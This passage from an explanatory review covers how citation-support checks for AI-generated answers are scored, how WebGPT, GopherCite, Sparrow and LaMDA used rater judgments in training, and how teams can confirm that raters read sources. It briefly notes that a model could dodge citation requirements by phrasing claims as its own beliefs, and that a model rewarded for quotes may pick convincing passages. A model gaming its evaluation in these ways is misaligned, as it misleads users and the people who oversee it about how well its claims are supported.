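To keep the task simple, Liu and colleagues judged whole sentences, because there is no clear definition of a single claim. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* instead split each sentence into subclaims and rewrote them to stand alone. Raters scored each subclaim separately and could switch between the original and rewritten wording, with the changes shown in colour. This comparison is useful because a rewritten subclaim that has lost a qualification might pass when the original would have failed.

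Checking each claim separately usually gives a higher score than checking whole sentences. In the Webb answer, the sentence about the exoplanet and the Pillars of Creation fails as a whole, but one of its two claims passes. Suppose every sentence in an answer makes three claims, and each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported. Then, on average, 90% of the claims pass but only about 73% of the sentences do (0.9³).

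Protocols also score partial support differently. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gave it half a point. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a long-running series of evaluations backed by the US standards institute NIST, which trained and provided the raters. To cover more topics, the organisers had raters judge only the first citation in each sentence. A sentence without citations automatically counted as unsupported.

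*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) uses 1 for full support, 0 for partial and −1 for none, and scores each source separately, so two partial sources can never add up to full support. The same four statements get quite different results under these rules:

| Treatment of partial support | Result for the four statements |
|---|---|
| Counts if the citations suffice together | Recall 50%, precision 75% |
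| Half a point, first citation only | Recall 38%, precision 50% |
| 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, each source separately | Average score 0, with full support from 25% of citations |
| Any gap fails the whole answer | Fail |

Raters can also disagree about where partial support begins. One answer in the TREC evaluation claims that the singer Taylor Swift became "less naive and more discerning" in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage includes the remark that "now she's way less naive". By the written definition, this looks like partial support. The language model GPT-4o labeled it that way, but the human rater labeled it as no support. Across 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages, raters found no support in 35% and GPT-4o in 18%. Their labels matched in 56% of pairs.

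On another set of topics, raters saw GPT-4o's label before choosing, and agreement was 72%. Seeing the label may not explain the whole increase, because the topics differed, but the result is a reason to hide both the source and other verdicts from raters.

### Inference and common knowledge

Some protocols allow less inference than Rashkin and colleagues do. *MedCite* (2025), which covers medical answers, counts a statement as fully supported only if the source directly addresses all its key terms. A source about a class of treatments may qualify only as partial support for a statement about one treatment in that class. For example, a page on statins would not fully support a claim about atorvastatin, a type of statin. This caution is reasonable because a finding about a class of drugs may not hold for every drug in it. But in the Harrison example, this rule could reject a correct claim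 because the source doesn't state his age.

*CompareDR* (2026) sets a more useful limit in its instructions for an automated judge. The judge may combine several pieces of evidence to support a claim, but may not supply a missing premise. The Harrison claim should pass because the source gives both dates. The claim about "The Lord of the Rings" should fail because the source doesn't establish that the three films make up the trilogy.

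A stricter rule may make it easier for raters to agree. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, counts a claim as supported only if the cited document clearly and directly contains its core facts, with no option for partial support. Two people who judged 100 claims reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. However, the claims were different from Rashkin and colleagues', so the stricter rule may not explain the high agreement.

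An attribution check also needs a rule for whether common knowledge requires a source. Liu and colleagues require a source for every statement about the external world, including "The sky is blue", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. The rule applies even when nobody could realistically provide a source, as with the number of breaths that the basketball player LeBron James took in February 2023. Questions, commands and statements about the speaker are exempt.

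This approach spares raters from having to decide what is common knowledge, but it means that harmless sentences can lower recall. If statement 4 in the invented answer were "The sky is blue" and the protocol exempted common knowledge, as WebGPT's did, recall would rise from 2/4 to 2/3 and F1 from 0.60 to 0.71.

The guidelines exempt statements about the speaker, so "The moon landing was staged" needs a citation but "I believe that the moon landing was staged" does not. A model could therefore avoid the requirement by presenting its claims as beliefs, and training on the resulting scores might encourage this.

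### Dead links and paywalls

A rater who can't open a page can't tell whether it supports the claim. Liu and colleagues gave raters a separate option for this. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a fault and uses software that gives a citation 0 for accessibility if the page is missing, blocked or too slow to load. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) left such pages, about 15% of web addresses, out of every calculation that needed the source's text.

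Suppose 15 of 100 citations don't open and 60 of the other 85 support their statements. Precision is 71% if the team leaves out the 15 and 60% if it counts them as failures.

Which is better depends on the purpose. Venkit and colleagues point out that users probably couldn't open these pages either, which is an argument for counting them as failures if the aim is to measure how well users can verify an answer. But if a developer trains a model on the ratings, penalising paywalled pages could teach it to cite a free blog instead of the journal article the blog summarises.

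*CompareDR* does not count a failed download as a contradiction. It has no label for an irrelevant page, so it labels both irrelevant pages and pages that never loaded "insufficient material". Someone using the results to improve a system would want to know which problem occurred, because a better link fixes only one of them.

### Checks for long research reports

Since 2025, several teams have adapted the check to "deep research" systems, which can draw on hundreds of web sources to write one long report. One difficulty is deciding which citation belongs to which sentence. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a sentence-by-sentence check of answers of up to 400 words. In its sample answer, on the social impact of sport, two sentences about racial and gender inequality have no citation, but the next sentence,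 about the cost of equipment and coaching, ends with one.

Under TREC's 2024 rule, the two sentences without a citation count as having no support. Onweller and colleagues instead apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so the source on costs would also have to support the sentences on inequality. TREC's rule penalises a system that cites once per paragraph, and the rule Onweller and colleagues use can attach a citation to claims it was never meant to cover. The guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) leave more to the rater, who looks for the relevant citation in the surrounding text and the reference list.

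Onweller and colleagues also score each citation separately for whether the link works, whether the page is on topic and whether it supports the facts. In reports by GPT-5.4, all the links worked and 94% of the cited pages were on topic, but only 48% passed the factual check. A rater who checked only that each page was on topic would have approved nearly all the citations.

A language model assigns the factual scores, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments. Its instructions are looser than AIS in one respect, because a claim passes if the source either supports it or is consistent with it. A claim fails if its facts are absent from the source. The subway answer meets both the passing and the failing condition, because "late 1904" is consistent with "1904" but the source doesn't include the word "late".

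Venkit and colleagues extend the check to sources that a statement doesn't cite. They build one grid of which statements cite which sources, and have a language model fill in another with which sources support which statements. Comparing the grids shows whether the system found a supporting source but cited the wrong one, or whether none of its sources supports the statement. Both faults lower recall in Liu and colleagues' scheme. A report with 40 statements and 30 sources needs 1,200 comparisons, which is too many for most projects that rely on human raters. Two people did 100 of the comparisons by hand, and their verdicts correlated only moderately with the model's (0.62).

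Some systems use several models to read sources and write notes, and another to write the report from those notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, raters compare the report with the notes and a list of verified sources, and don't need to open any web pages. This can reveal whether the writing model misused the notes. But if a note misrepresents its source and the writing model copies it faithfully, raters will miss the mistake, so this isn't a source check.

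*CompareDR* gives each claim separate verdicts on its citation and its truth. Other sources can help establish that a claim is true, but they can't change a failing verdict on the citation.

Long reports often contain more claims than a person can check. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts choose the five to eight claims they considered central to each report. This makes the task manageable but leaves unsupported details elsewhere in the report unchecked. Two judges may also check different claims. When Hwang and colleagues had the experts and a language model judge the same claims, agreement rose to 69% for citation recall and 75% for precision, with the experts usually stricter.

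They also tested whether deeper expertise changes the verdict. Computer scientists rated reports on questions within or near their field, and experts rated reports on questions they had written about topics they knew very well. Agreement with the model about which of two reports had better citation recall fell from 63% to 53%. With only 60 and 75 comparisons in the two groups, that difference could easily be chance. But Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature well have more specific expectations of how much support a claim needs. If that is right, a team has to decide whose standards to apply, because a specialist isn't the "generic hearer" of the AIS definition.

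## How has source checking been built into the ratings that train models?

In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Google described systems that learned from raters' judgments of evidence. Raters read extracts, and none of the systems required them to open a cited page before giving a judgment used in training. The systems differ most in how their developers used a rater's verdict on whether the evidence supported an answer. The verdict could inform an overall preference, be a label for the reward model to predict, or determine whether the system used the answer.

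### WebGPT's seven-step comparison

The references in WebGPT's answers were passages that the model had quoted while browsing, each with the title and domain of its page. The browsing software accepted a quotation only if its text appeared on the page, so raters didn't have to look out for invented ones. To compare two answers, Nakano and colleagues gave raters this procedure:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or nobody should answer it.
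2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references that the answer relies on.
4. Mark how well supported each claim is, and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and on coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and choose the more useful answer overall.

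Raters were to use their best judgment in the last step, since no formula connected it to the others. A rough order of priorities put unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer dealt with the core question. A rater who had marked the claim about the Webb telescope's "first direct image of an exoplanet" as unsupported should therefore have leaned towards the duller answer, but could still choose the exciting one.

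Raters judged whether the references supported the model's answers and did no research of their own. This made their task simpler, but the model chose the passages, and Nakano and colleagues warn that letting it do so rewards it for picking convincing ones.

For most of the project, raters had to complete the full procedure on only 10% of tasks and could skip everything except the final preference on the rest. If that split had applied to all of the roughly 21,500 comparisons, about 2,150 would have required a claim-by-claim check. Raters may have checked claims in many of the others, using the optional form or in their heads, but the paper doesn't report how many. Towards the end, the team required two of the step 6 comparisons, on unsupported information and coherence, on every task. The team doesn't explain the 10% rule, but comparisons averaged about ten minutes, so saving time is an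 obvious reason.

The team used only the final preference in training. They also merged "much better" with "better", so an answer that won because its rival contained a made-up central claim got the same label as one that won by reading slightly more smoothly. The published dataset of 19,578 comparisons includes the questions, quotations, answers and preference scores but not the support annotations, so anyone who trains on it can't tell which preferences followed a full check.

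Nakano and colleagues had the reward model predict some of the other annotations alongside the preference, as an auxiliary loss, and found no significant improvement in its accuracy on comparisons it hadn't seen. This test measured how well the reward model predicted preferences, not how well it detected unsupported claims, so it doesn't show that support annotations are useless for training. If raters sometimes preferred an unsupported answer, a reward model that got better at detecting missing support might not get any better at predicting their choices. Most of the annotations were also optional, so the reward model may have had few to learn from.

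The preferences were fairly noisy. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, and raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time, with a tie against a preference counting as half an agreement. Random choices would score about 50% under that rule. The raters had good conditions for careful work. Most had a degree, they had passed a paid trial of several hours, and they earned an hourly rate, so reading the references did not lower their pay. In Liu and colleagues' study of search engines, raters agreed on 82% of verdicts about support, and in Rashkin and colleagues' tests they agreed on 88% to 92%. The tasks were too different to compare exactly, but it makes sense that people agree more often about whether a passage supports a claim than about which of two long answers is more useful.

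### GopherCite's quotes and support judgments

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, made the judgment of whether sources support an answer more central to training. DeepMind's system, GopherCite, used a language model with 280 billion parameters. It answered each question with a short claim, the title of a page and one quote from that page. The software restricted the quote to text that appeared in the retrieved documents. Without this restriction, the largest model quoted its sources perfectly only about 75% of the time after its first round of training.

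Raters saw two answers side by side and ticked up to two boxes for each. An answer was "plausible" if it was "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation". It was "supported" if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters then chose the answer they preferred and explained the choice in at least seven words. If only one answer had both ticks, they were to prefer it.

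Two of GopherCite's answers show why the rating form needs both a "plausible" and a "supported" box. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the system replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that statement. The answer was marked "supported" but not "plausible" because it didn't explain anything. Asked for the most famous building in Rennes, the system named the cathedral. That answer was plausible, but the quote established only that the cathedral exists and has been a listed monument since 1906.

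GopherCite's "supported" standard differs slightly from Rashkin and colleagues' "according to this source" test. Menick and colleagues told raters to withhold the tick if they knew that the answer was false, even though the same instructions told them to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. A false claim that matches its source would pass Rashkin and colleagues' test whoever judged it, but under GopherCite's protocol the result could depend on what the rater already knew.

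The form used tick boxes, so an answer failed unless a rater approved it. This protects against approval by default, but a rater in a hurry could fail good answers, as with Liu and colleagues' form.

The main limitation is that GopherCite's raters couldn't fully check a source, because they saw only the quote and the page's title. The interface didn't show the page's address, and raters were told not to use outside tools such as Google. Suppose GopherCite had produced the claim that Webb took the first image of an exoplanet and had quoted the headline of Kelvey's article, "Nasa reveals first ever image of planet outside our solar system". The quote would have been exact, and a careful rater would have had good reason to tick "supported", because the correction further down the article would not have appeared on the screen.

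Menick and colleagues gave the reward model only the quote, not the full document, so that it would have the same information as the raters. It therefore couldn't learn to penalise the omission of a qualification that appeared only elsewhere in the document.

### GopherCite's training data

Menick and colleagues recruited raters by testing whether they agreed with the researchers. In the first round, 100 people judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. To qualify, they had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on plausibility and support, and also on overall preference. Of these candidates, 24 qualified. After three more rounds, the pool had 113 members, who provided all the human ratings used in training.

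The reward model learned from 33,242 pairs of answers. Raters judged 27,425 of these. The researchers generated the other 5,817 from FEVER, a dataset of claims that people had already labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. They used several recipes, including these two:

- One pair had the same quote under both answers, but one answer affirmed the claim and the other denied it.
- Another pair had the same answer twice, once with the real quote and once with a fake quote made of random sentences.

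These pairs isolate the relation between answer and evidence better than ordinary comparisons do, because only the quote differs and the reward model has nothing else to learn from. In an ordinary comparison, raters can prefer an answer because it is shorter, clearer or better supported, and the record doesn't show which. The researchers rated 50 of the generated comparisons themselves and agreed with the automatic preference in 87% of them.

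The support judgment also became a target in its own right. The reward model had to predict which answer raters preferred and, for each answer separately, whether they had found it both supported and plausible. Training minimised the average of the two errors:

total loss = ½ × (preference loss + supported-and-plausible loss)

The second term, the supported-and-plausible loss, matters most when both answers in a pair are bad. Suppose a rater finds both unsupported but slightly prefers the first because it is better written. The preference loss only trains the reward model to score the first answer above the second, while the supported-and-plausible loss trains it to classify both as failures.

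### How much the reward model helped

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 questions from Natural Questions, which mostly have short factual answers, and 121 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters judged both supported and plausible. The margins of error are about 6 to 8 percentage points at 90% confidence.

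| How GopherCite produced the answer | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on approved answers, first draft | 50% | 36% |
| Fine-tuned on approved answers, best of 64 drafts | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, first draft | 61% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 75% | 67% |

The headline figures, 80% and 67%, are the best in each column. Having the reward model choose among 64 drafts raised the share of good answers by 30 points on Natural Questions and by about 22 on ELI5, without any change to the model that wrote them. That model was often already producing good drafts, and the reward model had learned enough from the ratings to pick them out.

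For the Natural Questions test, Menick and colleagues also paired the dataset's own correct answers with various kinds of evidence. When the evidence was a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, raters passed only 3.5% of the answers, so they weren't approving answers just for being correct. Raters passed 83.5% when the evidence was the paragraph that the dataset's annotators had chosen. GopherCite's 80% therefore looks close to the practical ceiling for this test.

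The ELI5 result probably overstates GopherCite's performance. The researchers kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, and they acknowledge that such questions are more likely to have an answer that a source can support. A later DeepMind team also got a different result when it tested the same version of GopherCite on 121 ELI5 questions with the same procedure: raters passed 59% of its answers. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance, but it suggests treating small differences between systems with caution.

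### Sparrow and LaMDA

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that could decide for itself whether to search the web. Beside each answer that used evidence, the team showed raters up to 500 characters of a web page, taken from around the snippet displayed in Google's search results. Unlike GopherCite, Sparrow didn't select the passage itself, so it had less opportunity to pick one that made its answer look good, though a fragment chosen by a search engine can also lack important context.

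Before they saw any answers, raters decided whether the system should search the internet to support its reply. They then judged whether each answer with evidence was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. For each answer without evidence, they judged whether quotations from the internet could have supported it. They chose the best answer only after making these judgments. In one round of data collection, they chose from four answers, two with evidence and two without, so their choices also taught the system when to show evidence.

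Asking raters about the need for evidence before showing them the answers seems to have mattered. When raters had wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, they changed their minds 51% of the time after reading its answer. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source from raters at first because of a similar problem. In both cases, people adjust their standards to fit what they are shown.

Sparrow's reward model learned to predict the joint verdict on support and plausibility, as GopherCite's did. Raters could also report that every answer in a comparison was poor, and training then pushed those answers' scores below zero. Glaese and colleagues found that these two additions improved the prediction of preferences, the opposite of WebGPT's result, possibly because Sparrow's raters answered the support questions for every option, whereas WebGPT's annotations were mostly optional. Nobody tested this explanation,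 and the two projects also differed in their models, questions and forms.

When the best Sparrow model gave evidence with an answer, raters judged the answer supported and plausible 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a version that relied on written prompts and always searched. Sparrow gave evidence on 84% of the turns where raters thought it was necessary, so roughly 66% of those turns (0.84 × 0.78) had a supported and plausible answer with evidence.

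Google's chatbot LaMDA learned from corrections instead of preferences. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had raters go through conversations and decide whether each of the model's statements needed a source. If it did, the rater researched it with a search tool, a calculator and a translator, and could then rewrite it. Raters who used material from the open web had to add the URLs of their sources. The search tool returned short snippets, so these raters also checked extracts, but they chose their own searches and could find evidence against the model's claim.

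The model learned to imitate both the searches and the rewriting. In one conversation, its draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The model searched twice and found no support for this. It replaced the claim with one about Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arrangement and linked to a gallery's page.

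Thoppilan and colleagues report that known sources could support 73.2% of LaMDA's responses that made claims about the world. They also report a "citation accuracy" of 65%, which is the share of responses needing a web address that included one, whether or not the page supported the claim. In the Webb example, a link to NASA's page on LHS 475 b would count.

The table compares how the four projects produced their training data.

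| System | Evidence the rater saw | Judgment the rater made | What the model learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Passages quoted by the model | Overall preference, with support for each claim on some tasks | Overall preference |
| GopherCite | One quote and a page title | Plausibility, support and preference | Preference and the joint verdict |
| Sparrow | Up to 500 characters from a page | Need for evidence, plausibility, support and preference | Preference and the joint verdict |
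| LaMDA | Snippets from the rater's own searches | Whether a claim needed a source, and how to correct it | The rater's searches and corrections |

### Preference, training target or gate

The same verdict on whether an answer is supported can have quite different effects on a model, depending on where in training it is used. Suppose there are two drafts of the Webb answer. The exciting draft, which makes the exoplanet claim, has a preference score of 2.0, but a reward model estimates only a 20% chance that it is supported. The dull draft has a preference score of 1.0 and a 90% chance of being supported.

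If support is just an instruction to raters, as in WebGPT, only their preference score affects training, so a more exciting draft can win despite an unsupported claim. Some raters may notice the claim and penalize it, but raters who miss it or care more about usefulness can outweigh them. The model learns to provide as much support as the average rater rewards, and it can make up for missing support by being more useful or better written.

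A separate training target at least preserves the verdict. The developer can see what the reward model predicts about support and could add it to the preference score with some weight w:

combined score = preference score + w × predicted chance of support

With w = 2, the exciting draft scores 2.4 and the dull one 2.8, so the dull draft wins. If polishing the exciting draft raises its preference score to 3.0, its total becomes 3.4 and it wins again. A weighted sum penalizes unsupported claims, but a draft that contains them can still win.

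GopherCite and Sparrow used support judgments less directly. Both trained their reward models partly to predict support, but ranked answers by a score for overall preference. Sparrow's full reward also included terms for following rules, valid output and conciseness, but no separate bonus for support. In both systems' reinforcement learning, support judgments could therefore influence the answering model only through their effect on the preference score.

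A gate rejects any answer that fails its test, however good the answer is otherwise. A gate that requires at least a 50% chance of support rejects both versions of the exciting draft. Menick and colleagues used gates at two points, with different effects.

In the first round of training, GopherCite's answering model learned only from examples that raters had found both supported and plausible. This was not enough to make the model reliable, since only 50% of its first drafts on Natural Questions and 36% on ELI5 then met that standard. The examples included no bad answers, so they could not teach the model which mistakes to avoid. The training was also deliberately brief, which may have limited what the model learned.

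The other gate applied when GopherCite answered questions. If the best draft's reward score fell below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know". With the threshold set so that it attempted 70% of questions, about 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible. Out of 100 Natural Questions, the gate would reduce bad answers from about 20 to 7 but also good answers from about 80 to 63, so it would withhold 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. Out of 100 ELI5 questions, it would withhold about 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones.

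A gate like this doesn't change the model that writes the answers unless a developer builds it into the reward. The model can then learn to avoid whatever the gate rejects, including true claims that are hard to source. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Supporting it directly would take a list of every president's occupations, which won't fit in one short quote. Rewarding a model only when it provides a supporting quote encourages it to avoid such claims and stick to facts that someone has already written down in a sentence. The gate's reliability also depends on the verdict it uses. GopherCite's support scores were high even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, where most of its answers were false.

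None of the four projects trained the same model in all three ways, so there is no direct evidence about which works best. The case for recording support separately is stronger than WebGPT's negative result suggests, because developers can decide later whether to use the verdict as a target or as a gate, but they can't recover it from the preference alone.

### What these procedures reveal about current assistants

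These procedures show what was possible in 2021 and 2022, but not how companies train the search and research assistants now in use. Those assistants' citations don't show this either. In Onweller and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4, for example, nearly all the cited pages were on topic, but only about half passed the factual check. This gap could result from training that rewarded relevant-looking links, or from training that rewarded citations supporting the model's claims but failed to teach the model to provide them.

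Public preference data have the same limitation as WebGPT's. A Search Arena vote records which answer won but not how the voter judged its sources, so a reward model trained on those votes alone would learn whether sources support an answer only to the extent that voters noticed. Outsiders could establish whether a current assistant learned from source checks only if its developer disclosed whether raters saw whole pages or extracts, and whether their judgments of support affected the reward.

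## Do raters do the checking, and how can that be confirmed?

It is unknown how often paid raters carry out the source checks that a protocol requires. Studies of attribution report how raters were chosen, how often they agreed and sometimes how long they took, but a published compliance rate is hard to find. The closest evidence comes from two experiments in crowd work, where people do small tasks online for a few cents each. In both, workers were more careful when they had to produce something from the page, but neither experiment measured how much of the page they read.

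### What attribution studies report instead

Instructions, training and pay probably lead raters to check far more than the one cited answer in ten that people looked into when nobody required it. The published figures are consistent with this but don't confirm it. Liu and colleagues' raters found that about a quarter of citations didn't support their sentences, so they can't have been approving everything. Two people who each approved a random three-quarters of citations would agree about 63% of the time, well below these raters' 82%. But raters could also agree without checking the sources, for example if they all trusted any link to NASA.

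Anyone with Liu and colleagues' data could roughly estimate how often raters complied by calculating the share of "supported" verdicts for which the passage the rater pasted in appears on the cited page. Liu and colleagues instead used the passages to measure how closely the search engines copied their sources.

Rashkin and colleagues timed raters and audited their verdicts. The average time for a chatbot answer fell from 137 seconds at the start of the main rating work to 73 at the end, perhaps because raters had become practised or had begun to skim. Audited quality stayed at 97% or above, so practice is the likelier explanation. But when most answers are good, auditing verdicts is a weak way to test whether raters are reading. In one dataset, 88% of the best model's understandable answers passed, so a rater who approved all of them unread would have been right about 88% of the time. These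 raters also had the source on their screens, so the figures don't measure whether raters follow links.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers use human raters to evaluate long texts, found that 6% of papers filter out low-quality data, for example with attention checks, and 22% include procedures to ensure the quality of ratings. These procedures usually aim to make ratings consistent, through training, pilot studies or rules such as keeping only unanimous ratings. Neither the filtering nor the procedures necessarily show whether raters opened the cited links.

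Some attribution studies select their raters carefully. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) admitted 31 people who had a success rate above 96% on earlier tasks and did well on a trial. *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (2024) describes nine pilot studies and a final group of 68 raters. But raters know they are being assessed during a trial, and the habits they show on a few trial answers may not last through hundreds of paid ones. The fact-checking study also used quality-control questions during the main task to find and remove poor raters.

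### Verifiable questions before a rating

In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) paid workers five cents each time they rated a Wikipedia article, and compared their ratings with those of Wikipedia administrators. In the first experiment, workers scored 14 articles for accuracy, neutrality and other qualities. They also had to write what improvements each article needed, mainly as a check on whether they had looked at it.

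Many workers apparently hadn't read the articles they rated. Of the 210 comments, 102 were useless, including one worker's request for "More pictures to break up the text" on every article. Workers also submitted 64 ratings in under a minute, which is probably too fast to have read the article. Kittur and colleagues flagged 123 ratings (59%) as potentially invalid for one or both reasons. They refused to pay for invalid responses, but the risk of losing five cents evidently didn't deter these workers.

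Eight workers produced 90 of the 123 suspect ratings, so Kittur and colleagues blame a small group rather than widespread cheating. But more than a quarter of the other 50 workers' ratings were also suspect (33 of at most 120).

For the second experiment, Kittur and colleagues changed the form so that workers had to enter how many references, images and sections an article had, and summarise it in four to six keywords, before rating its quality. They wanted faking a believable response to take as much work as doing the task honestly.

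| | Comment box only | Verifiable questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings collected | 210 | 277 |
| Useless comments or summaries | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Ratings made in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time per rating | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The change in behaviour is large, but it is uncertain whether the ratings improved. With only 14 articles, a rise in the correlation from 0.50 to 0.66 could easily be chance. The figures for useless comments also exaggerate the contrast slightly, because a comment like "well written" counted as useless in the first experiment even if the worker meant it. And since workers chose which tasks to accept, some who would have rushed may have avoided the longer form, which would help a project without making careless workers more careful.

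Part of the extra time went on counting, and a worker can count an article's references without reading the article. A better question for a source check would be one whose answer is in the passage the rater needs to read. For the NASA page on LHS 475 b, the question could be "How did astronomers detect the planet?" A rater who finds the answer, from its transits, has also found the fact that undermines the claim about a first direct image. But someone has to write such a question for each citation, which requires doing the check first.

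### A required excerpt

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016), workers supplied evidence for their own ratings, so nobody had to write questions. They judged whether a web page was relevant to a search such as "dogs for adoption". In the standard version, they only rated the page on a four-point scale, while in the other they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. Both versions paid five cents, were open to anyone and contained no planted items. Five workers rated each of 700 pages in each version, and the researchers compared their ratings with existing judgments from TREC.

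When the researchers reduced the scale to relevant or not, individual workers were right 65% of the time in the standard version and 80% with the excerpt. Always answering "relevant" would have scored 54%, not much below the standard version. Combining five workers' verdicts narrowed the gap, with 86% accuracy in the standard version and 92% with the excerpt.

The researchers ignored the excerpts when calculating these gains, so the gains came from the requirement alone. Workers may have read more carefully because they had to find a passage, or because they thought someone might inspect it. Accuracy rose further, from 92% to 96%, when the researchers dropped judgments whose excerpts had little in common with other workers' excerpts for the same page.

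Requiring an excerpt added very little time for regular workers. Those who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds per task with the excerpt and 27 without. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that people have to find a supporting passage anyway to reach a decision, and the form only makes this step visible. These regulars were 8% of the workers and provided about half of the judgments. They sped up with experience, so the two-second difference does not apply to newcomers.

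A source check may not benefit as much. The first few sentences of a page are often enough to show that it's relevant to adopting a dog, but whether a page supports a claim may depend on a single sentence near the end, and 29 seconds is not long to find it. As in Kittur and colleagues' study, the longer form may also have put off some careless workers.

McDonnell and colleagues also had to allow for pages without suitable text, such as those made up mostly of images. Workers could type a fixed phrase instead of an excerpt, and did so in roughly 10% of cases, many of them probably legitimate. A team that allows a similar exception can compare how often each rater uses it. If most use it for 10% of citations and one uses it for 40%, that rater's work is worth auditing.

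### What each requirement proves

Every common way to enforce a source check leaves evidence of something less than reading.

| Requirement | What it establishes | How a rater can satisfy it without reading |
|---|---|---|
| A click on every link | The page opened | Open all the links in tabs and close them |
| A minimum time on the page | The page stayed open | Work on something else until the time is up |
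| A copied passage, matched against the page | The passage is on the page | Search the page for a word from the claim and paste the sentence around it |
| A written reason | The form contains an explanation | Reuse a stock sentence or have a language model write one |
| A planted wrong citation | The rater rejected or accepted a known error | Recognise the planted items, or reject everything |
| A second rater | The two verdicts match or differ | Give the verdict that the other rater will probably give |

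A minimum time works better as a hidden warning sign than as a visible countdown. If raters can see that the approve button unlocks after 30 seconds, everyone takes at least 30 seconds, and the times can no longer be used to tell who read the source. An unusually short time doesn't prove that a rater skipped the check, since an honest rater can check a two-sentence press notice in a few seconds.

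Software can confirm that a copied passage is on the page, but not that it supports the claim. If a rater searches NASA's page for "exoplanet" and pastes in the headline as support for the "first direct image" claim, the software will accept it, so a person still has to compare the passage with the claim.

Written reasons depend even more on somebody reading them. Kittur and colleagues' comment box didn't stop workers from rushing, but the comments made it possible to identify those who did. Rashkin and colleagues stopped requiring reasons after the pilot, which makes sense if the purpose is to find misunderstandings early.

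Standard attention checks are a poor way to confirm that raters check sources. In *ConVAWG* (2026), raters assessed artificial dialogues about violence against women and girls. Some dialogues were labelled "ATTENTION CHECK" and included an instruction to tick the box next to a quoted line. The researchers excluded anyone who failed more than two of these checks. Such checks test whether raters read the task screen, but a rater of cited answers could pass all of them without opening a source.

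### The arithmetic of planted citations

Planted wrong citations are the only requirement in the table that directly tests whether a rater catches errors. Suppose a rater does 200 tasks with one citation each, 5% of the tasks contain a planted wrong citation, and the rater skips 30% of the checks and approves those answers unread. The chance of approving a planted item on any one task is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, so:

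P(never caught) = (1 − 0.05 × 0.30)^200 ≈ 0.049

The rater has about a 5% chance of getting through all 200 tasks without approving a planted item. The calculation assumes that:

- each task has the same independent 5% chance of containing a planted item;
- the rater skips at random and can't tell which items are planted;
- a rater who does the check always notices the wrong citation;
- the team looks at the results and treats a single miss as being caught.

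Raters may well recognise planted items, especially if the team reuses them or makes them crude. If this rater spots half of them and checks those properly, the chance of never being caught rises from 5% to 22%. When a claim about a telescope cites a cake recipe, the rater can see the problem from the page title alone. NASA's page on LHS 475 b would be a much better planted item for the exoplanet claim, because it is on topic and from a trustworthy site, so the rater has to read it to see the problem.

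If the planted items are harder, careful raters will miss some too. Suppose the 200 tasks contain exactly ten planted items, and raters overlook the problem in 10% of the planted items they check. A rater who does every check then misses 10% of the planted items, while one who skips 30% of checks misses 37% (the 30% skipped plus a tenth of the other 70%). The table shows how often a team would flag each rater.

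| Misses that lead to a flag | Careful rater flagged | Rater who skips 30% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 65% | 99% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 93% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 78% |
| 4 or more | 1% | 54% |

Dismissing raters after one miss would remove most of the careful ones. Auditing raters after three misses is reasonable in this example, though more than a fifth of those who skip the checks would avoid an audit. Some planted items also need correct citations, because a rater who rejects everything would catch all the wrong ones.

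A team can't learn much about one rater's habits from ten planted items, but it can estimate the overall compliance rate from many raters' results. Suppose 50 raters see ten wrong citations each and reject 63% of the 500. If raters reject 90% of the same citations in a supervised session, where they certainly read the pages, then compliance is about 0.63 / 0.90, or 70%. If they reject only 80% in the supervised session, the estimate becomes 79%. The team therefore has to measure how hard its planted items are before it can infer how often raters skip the check.

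### A second rater

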